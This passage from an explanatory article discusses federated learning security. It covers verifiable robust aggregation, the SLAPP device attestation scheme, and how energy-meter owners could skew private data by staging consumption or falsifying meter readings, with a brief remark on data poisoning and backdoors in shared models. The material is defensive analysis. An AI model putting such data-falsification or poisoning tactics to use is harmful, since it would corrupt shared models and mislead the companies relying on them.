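Robust averaging also conflicts with privacy, because it has to compare updates that secure aggregation hides. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain that sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes a lot of computation. In their system, the server sees all the updates and proves to outsiders that it excluded unusual ones by the agreed rule and averaged the rest correctly. The proofs take minutes and don't reveal which devices were excluded. This protects participants from a dishonest server, but the filtering assumes that at most half of the participants are malicious.

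SLAPP doesn't need such a limit, because it checks each device separately and works however many have malware. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest combining SLAPP with robust averaging, because it doesn't cover attacks on a device's hardware or surroundings. The combination seems sensible where the server is allowed to see the updates.

### A working meter and a rented heater

SLAPP's guarantee, like VECODI's, covers data only once they enter the chip, so an owner could replace the prototype's separate energy meter with a device that sends invented readings.

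The owner can skew the data without opening the case. If he wants the midday tariff, he can run a rented heater at noon while the company is collecting its data. The meter measures the power correctly, the approved code adds the noise, and the answer is within the permitted range. An independent meter at the local substation would register the heater too.

If 500 owners do this, they raise the estimate by 5 points. At ε = 0.1, they would raise it by 53 points if they could make their meters always report yes. Staged readings should also do less harm to a trained model than invented updates. Mouri and colleagues note that attackers who falsify only the training data have had little success in lowering a shared model's accuracy, though this is weaker evidence about backdoors.

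The company could make staging more expensive by choosing the days at random without announcing them. The owner would then have to run the heater every day, in which case his home really would use a lot of power at noon.
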